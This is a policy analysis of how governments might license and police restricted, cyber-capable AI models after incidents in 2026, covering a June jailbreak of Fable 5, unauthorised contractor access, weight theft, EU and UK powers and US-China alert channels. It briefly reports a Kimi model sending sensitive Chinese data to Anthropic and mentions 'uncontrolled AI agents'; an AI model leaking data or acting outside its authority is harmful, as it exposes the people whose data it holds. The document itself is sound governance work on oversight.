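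The most dangerous model versions would run only inside isolated, closely recorded copies of real systems. Developers would use the findings to train other models that only detect and repair flaws, and would release those models more widely.

A rule based on a model's measured ability is fairer than one based on a company's name or reputation. If regulators had used such a rule in June, they would have had to explain why Fable needed an order and similarly capable models did not. The proposal would also give most defenders the repairs without giving them an attack tool.

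But the paper doesn't specify the tiers' boundaries or who would set them. A model's score also depends on the tools around it, and the score can go out of date quickly, as happened when Anthropic updated Mythos Preview without renaming it. A tier would have to apply to a particular version with particular safeguards, and lapse if either changed much. Mythos and Fable would then belong in different tiers even though they have the same weights.

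A purely defensive model is also probably impossible to build. Repairing a flaw requires understanding it, and attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixed. The July accidents at OpenAI and UK AISI showed that the isolated environments are another weak point.

The proposal still depends on controlling access. Zhuo and colleagues argue that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available", partly because restricted models can leak. Yet they suggest the same kind of control for their own most dangerous models, and acknowledge that limiting these to responsible researchers would be a major challenge. Their tiers would help a regulator decide how strict the access conditions should be, but the conditions would still be needed.

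### What laboratories and nuclear sites must do after a loss

Two older American regulatory systems license things that are useful but dangerous if misused. The select agent rules cover pathogens and toxins such as anthrax and ricin, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian holders of nuclear material. The details below are from the regulations as they stood in 2025. An executive order in May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its rules, so some nuclear requirements may have changed since.

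Under 42 C.F.R. § 73.19, a laboratory that discovers the theft or loss of a select agent must immediately notify the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, as well as the police. It must send a full written report within seven days. The duty applies even if the laboratory has already recovered the material or knows who took it.

The nuclear rules vary with the material and the amount. Under 10 C.F.R. § 74.11, a licence holder with at least one gram of plutonium or of certain kinds of uranium must notify the NRC within one hour of discovering a loss, theft or attempted theft. For radioactive material in general, 10 C.F.R. § 20.2201 requires the holder to telephone the NRC immediately if a large amount is missing and could expose the public to radiation. The holder must report smaller amounts only if they are still missing after 30 days. Within 30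 days of the call, the holder must also send a written report explaining how it will prevent another loss.

Neither regime automatically cancels the licence. The select agent authorities may suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration if it doesn't follow the rules or if public health requires it. The laboratory must then stop using the material at once, secure it and follow instructions for disposing of it. The laboratory has 30 days to appeal.

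The NRC may change, suspend or revoke a licence, and after revoking one it may take back nuclear material such as plutonium. An order to do so can take effect immediately if public safety requires it or the violation was deliberate. The licence holder can then ask for a quick decision on whether the order rests on adequate evidence or on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". Anthropic had no such procedure in June.

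In 2007 the CDC used these powers to halt all select agent research at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a laboratory worker had caught brucellosis. The university later paid a $1 million penalty.

Under a rule like the one for select agents, Anthropic would have had to report the April access as soon as the company discovered it, even if it had already closed the account and identified everyone involved. The rule is worth borrowing, and because a report would not by itself threaten the licence, an honest company would have less reason to hide a small failure. To avoid receiving too many trivial reports, a regulator could follow the example of the nuclear rules and require a call within an hour for stolen weights, a report within a day for outsiders using a restricted model, and nothing for a shared password to an ordinary chatbot.

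### Where the comparison fails

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a developer can't detect it by checking its files, the way a nuclear site can discover missing material by counting what it has. The developer has to look for the act of copying, which makes network records much more important than an inventory.

Pathogens are a closer comparison, because a thief can take a tiny sample and grow more. But growing more takes a laboratory and some skill, and the thief has to carry the sample out. Someone with a stolen model can send identical copies to ten countries in an afternoon, and taking away the licence holder's copy wouldn't stop anyone from using them.

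Neither regime has a real equivalent to remote use. Someone must have physical access to plutonium to use it, but customers normally use Mythos remotely, even from another continent. Guarding a building protects the model's weights but does not stop unauthorised people from using the service. However, a developer can disable every customer's access within hours and see what each of them has been doing, which no laboratory can do.

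Restricted models also change faster than select agents. A select agent registration lasts up to three years, and anthrax doesn't change much in that time, but Anthropic has been replacing its restricted models every two or three months. A regulator would need to review a model's licence whenever the model's abilities or safeguards changed substantially. Strict rules would also shut out many more honest users, because few people need anthrax for their work but a great many programmers could use a model that finds flaws.

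### Matching the response to the failure

A regulator whose only options are to do nothing or switch off a model will usually choose badly, so it needs several responses that it can combine.

| Response | When it fits | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Order to correct a fault by a deadline | The developer has closed the route, and the fault is limited | Very little |
| Block on one customer or contractor | The route runs through that organisation and may still be open | Access at that organisation |
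| Fine | A company broke a clear duty, especially the duty to report | Nothing directly |
| Suspension of one tier or of new approvals | The same weakness probably affects many customers | Access for that tier or for new applicants |
| Suspension of the whole model | Serious harm is likely, and nothing narrower would stop it | All access, including for urgent defensive work |
| Loss of the licence | The company repeatedly or deliberately broke the rules | The service, until they find another |

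Whether to suspend access should depend above all on whether outsiders can still get in. Suspension is useful while a route is open and the developer can't find or close it. It is much less useful after the weights are stolen, because the thieves can keep using their copy while hospitals and software companies lose access. In that case, it would usually be better to let approved defenders keep using the model, and perhaps give more defenders access, while the developer secures what it still has. Suspension would then make sense only if the thieves could still reach something else, such as a newer model.

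The regulator also needs to know what the outsiders obtained, who they were and how much harm they could do with it. A few website designs are less worrying than a working exploit for a hospital's software. Unauthorised access to a model that adds little to what anyone can already buy is a weaker reason for suspension than access to one far more capable than the alternatives, even if the security failure was identical.

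The penalty should depend mainly on the company's conduct. A developer that found the problem itself, reported it within a day and had no earlier failures should normally get a correction order. One that hid it for a month should pay a large fine even if nobody was hurt, because the regulator can't supervise a company that conceals problems. The regulator should decide the penalty separately from whether to shut down the model, because a shutdown meant to punish the developer also punishes everyone who depends on the model.

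On the known facts, the appropriate response to the April case would have been to block the contractor until it had secured its accounts and to order Anthropic to check its other vendors. If Anthropic had learned of the access earlier and not reported it, a fine would have been reasonable under a law that required a report. Suspending Mythos Preview for everyone would have been justified only if Anthropic couldn't close the route used to gain access.

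The June jailbreak is a harder case, because it might have worked for any of Fable's users. An order to widen the filters within a few days might have been enough, since that is roughly how Anthropic solved the problem. A suspension of a few days could have been defensible if officials believed people were already using the technique for serious attacks. The regulator should then have had to publish its reasons, apart from real secrets, and produce evidence to extend the suspension.

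Often nobody will know at first what the intruders did. A short suspension may then be the only safe choice while the developer searches its records. If the developer can't find out because it didn't keep the logs its licence required, the regulator should be slower to restore access and should also fine the developer for the missing logs. Otherwise a company that kept poor records would be treated better than one whose records showed how bad the breach was.

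## What can governments do about restricted models built abroad?

Licence conditions are useful only to a government whose permission the developer needs, and most governments host no frontier developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an analysis by two researchers at the University of Surrey in Britain, reports that the fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from the United States or China.

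Countries other than the US and China face two dangers. The US or Chinese government may cut off a model that their banks, power companies and cyber agencies rely on, or people who want to attack them may obtain the model through a security failure at a foreign company. Both can happen at once, because an export order does not stop thieves who already have the weights from using them.

### What the June shutdown cost other countries

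Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic switched it off in June 2026. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British researchers had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it. Carns didn't name any of them, and a pilot that began that week can hardly have become essential to a hospital. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) expected little immediate economic harm in Europe for the same reason. Customers could also go back to an older Claude model, since the export control order covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

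The clearest named case is Legion LegalTech, the American company that sued over the order. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company alleged that its Canadian teams had lost access, significantly affecting its business.

Allies should probably worry more about who got access back first. On 26 June more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back, while foreign organisations had to wait until the order ended four days later. A four-day wait matters little, but in a longer emergency the same priorities could leave allied hospitals without the model for months. Buying access through a cloud company would not have helped. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the order applied to Anthropic itself, so customers of the big cloud platforms lost the models at the same time.

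The shutdown's political effect was larger than its practical one. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated it as the "kill switch" Europeans had long feared. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, argued that such control might give the United States more leverage at first but encourage allies to depend on it less (reported in Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026).

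Satellite navigation offers some support for Iwry's prediction. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski draw this comparison, but also show why Europe's response would be harder to repeat with AI. A navigation system stays useful for decades, while a frontier model falls behind within months and its builder has to keep paying for new ones.

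### Guaranteed access for allied defenders

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate access to frontier models as they negotiate secure supplies of energy and weapons. The country that hosts the developer would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its allies first, exempt some allied organisations and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement. Developers would also set up schemes that let national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied countries keep their access when other customers lose it.

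Such an exemption is technically feasible. The annex to Lutnick's letter of 26 June, sent two weeks after the order, could have listed Britain's NCSC or a French power company alongside the American organisations. If allies had agreed a list beforehand, Commerce could have attached it to the first letter, and approved defenders abroad might never have lost access.

Making the promise last is harder. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment and put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration cancelled it that May, before its main requirements took effect. An informal guarantee could disappear just as quickly. It may also require concessions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for closer access to American technology.

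Allies may need direct access to a model like Mythos less than their politicians suggest, because they get much of the benefit without it. When an American company uses the model to repair a web browser, people in Spain get the same patch. Lack of access matters more for software that only one country uses, such as a national payment system, because nobody abroad is likely to check it. A government with limited bargaining power should therefore start by requesting access for the people who maintain such systems.

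### Would wider access lead to more leaks?

More users mean more accounts that someone might share or steal. If each organisation has the same independent chance *p* of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one of *n* organisations does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table applies this formula to invented values of *p*. It assumes 200 organisations, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after its June expansion, and the last column adds 30 allied agencies and utilities.

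| Chance of a failure at each organisation | 50 organisations | 200 organisations | 230 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent a year | 39% | 87% | 90% |
| 0.1 per cent a year | 5% | 18% | 21% |

Adding 30 allied organisations raises the risk by only about three percentage points in either row, while better security at every organisation lowers it by far more. Guaranteeing access for a short list of allied defenders would therefore add little to the risk Anthropic has already accepted by approving so many customers. The real increase could be larger, because foreign spies would try harder to get into a national cyber agency than into an average software company. Organisations that share a careless contractor could also be breached at the same time, which the formula leaves out.

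Inspection is a more serious problem, because an American regulator can't easily visit a Polish power station to check which accounts are still active. The Polish government would have to vet the users, inspect them under the same login and record-keeping rules that apply to American customers, and report failures to the developer. An ally that refused these duties would have a weak claim to guaranteed access.

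The guarantee should also let a developer close a compromised account at once. A sensible agreement would have let Anthropic cut off the South Korean telecommunications company that worried American officials in the spring, but would have given the South Korean government the reasons and a way to restore access once the problem was fixed. Many other users abroad would need only a security product that runs the model in the background and returns only patches, which would give an intruder much less to steal.

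### Keeping a fallback at home

Few countries could replace an American frontier model with their own. Isambard-AI, Britain's most prominent public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts of power, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Under its plan of 3 June, the European Commission aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. The plan would involve an estimated €422 billion of investment across several technologies, and in June the Commission had not confirmed how to finance it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK, which would spread the cost, though it would still be large.

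Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most countries not to try to train frontier models. Important organisations should instead have two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries. They should also keep their own copy of an open-weight model and regularly practise switching to it. The computers to run such a model for a government and its critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

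The fallback would be noticeably weaker. In July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. When tested on writing exploits for 41 browser flaws, it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of them, while the best closed models did so for about 20. These tests measure attack, and defenders sorting through logs or reviewing code may notice less difference. Kimi K3 is also expensive to run, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips.

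A stored copy has a clear advantage over guaranteed access because no foreign government can switch it off. It also can't suffer a leak like the one in April, because its weights are already public. For a cyber agency, the best arrangement is probably guaranteed access to a frontier model for the hardest work and a stored model for emergencies. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a country with little money would almost certainly protect itself better today by improving basic security for its critical infrastructure than by training a model, because the AI-assisted attacks seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses.

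### The EU's powers

The EU has the strongest legal powers of any government outside the United States and China, because developers want to sell to its 450 million people. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

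That last duty is wider than its equivalents in American state law. The Act's preamble lists unauthorised access and circumvention of safety measures, as well as model theft, among the threats to consider. A preamble isn't binding by itself, but courts use it to interpret the articles, so the European Commission has good grounds to ask how a developer controls its contractors' accounts.

The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and test a model under Article 92, including through access to its source code. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

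These duties apply when a developer places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Under the Act, this means supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

| How the developer offers the model | Do the duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in the EU can sign up | Yes |
| Only a few approved European banks can use it | Probably, even if access is free |
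| Only organisations outside the EU can use it | Probably not |
| The developer uses it only for its own research | Generally not |
| Thieves run a stolen copy of an American-only model in Europe | Probably not, because the developer supplied nothing there |

The Act therefore probably does not cover a model that its developer keeps out of Europe, even if a leak of that model would endanger European hospitals. The gap has narrowed since June, because Anthropic's public and restricted models share the same weights. Anthropic would struggle to argue that Mythos 5 was outside the EU market while selling Fable 5 there, since the Act regulates the model and not just one way of serving it. The gap is still wide for unreleased research models, like the one that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

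The Act also doesn't help Europeans keep access to a model, because the Commission can order a developer to withdraw one but not to supply one. Withdrawal, its toughest measure, would leave European defenders without the model, as the American order did in June. The two governments' orders could also conflict. If the United States again forbade foreign access while the Commission was testing a model, the developer might have to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties, and it would almost certainly obey the American order.

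### Britain's tests and the Manchester Compact

Britain has no comparable law. UK AISI tests frontier models because their developers agree to it. A US government order overrides any such agreement with an American company. As worded, the order of 12 June barred Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 to UK AISI's British staff without a licence. Nobody has said publicly whether the order interrupted any tests. A British law requiring tests would not have solved the problem, because Britain can forbid a sale in its own territory but cannot overrule the US Commerce Department.

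The British government is seeking an international agreement first. In a speech on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always control AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants these principles to come before a dedicated British bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

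This order of events is defensible because the companies that matter most are American and Chinese, and a strict British law might only persuade them to launch elsewhere first. But the G20 normally works by consensus, and President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The compact may therefore be vague or purely voluntary.

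Britain could make some useful rules without the G20. Parliament could require banks, utilities and testing firms in Britain to report a compromised account on a restricted model, whoever built it. This duty would affect only organisations already under British law, and would give the NCSC early warning of a leak that began in Britain. The disclosure part of the compact could then extend the duty to other countries, if its negotiators define "incident" widely enough to include unauthorised access that has not yet hurt anyone.

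### China's draft export controls

China is also preparing to control who gets its models abroad. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already published in open-source releases or papers, and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

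The Chinese draft is nearly the opposite of what Lutnick ordered in June. The American order stopped a lawyer in Toronto from using Fable over the internet. Under the Chinese draft, the same lawyer could keep using a restricted Chinese model hosted in China, but the developer would need permission before a Canadian company could install that model on a server in Toronto.

The Chinese approach disrupts ordinary customers less and makes some sense as a way to protect the weights, since a copy on a foreign server is harder to guard. It does not stop outsiders from using someone else's account, as the April group did. It could also make the fallback that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend harder to maintain. A government can keep the open weights it has already downloaded, but the Chinese government would have more say over the next generation of models, and the stored model would slowly go out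 of date.

It is unclear how strictly China will apply the rules, because the ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes Beijing has become more worried about its open models. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Bessent said Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are" and pointed to an incident in which a Kimi model sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Bessent has an interest in portraying Chinese models as dangerous, but the concern is plausible because criminals can also use an open Chinese model against Chinese companies.

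### What states could tell each other

When someone gains unauthorised access to a restricted model abroad, a government mainly needs to know whether its own organisations are in danger. A useful warning would identify the version of the model and its safeguards, how the intruders got in, whether they still have access and what they probably obtained. If they got in through a contractor, naming it would let other countries check their own links to it. If they saved details of unpatched flaws, the companies that make the affected software should hear first. Sending a full list of those flaws to twenty governments would increase the risk of a leak.

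Close allies could share most of this through the intelligence and cyber agencies that already work together. The United States and China trust each other much less, but they have agreed in principle to exchange warnings. On 20 September, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents affecting national security, according to Newsday's *Bessent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

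Little else is public. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would disclose. In early October Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), Bessent added in November that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, but he gave no start date for the channel and did not explain how it would handle alerts.

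Those topics suggest that the channel could cover the theft of a model's weights by a criminal gang. Both countries would have reason to cooperate, because their hospitals and banks run much of the same software. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see such shared weaknesses as a promising area for cooperation, despite American accusations that China steals AI technology.

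The channel would be much less useful if one government suspected the other. If American officials did suspect in June that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, they might have alerted the intruders by calling Beijing. Each side might also fear that a warning about a stolen model would start a race to obtain a copy. The two governments could avoid part of this problem by agreeing to warn each other about threats to particular software without saying how they learned of them or who was responsible.

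Governments would also need to decide whether access alone justifies an alert, or whether someone must first use the model to do harm. Even if access alone were enough, the US government could not have warned anyone about the April access to Mythos Preview until Anthropic or a journalist told American officials.
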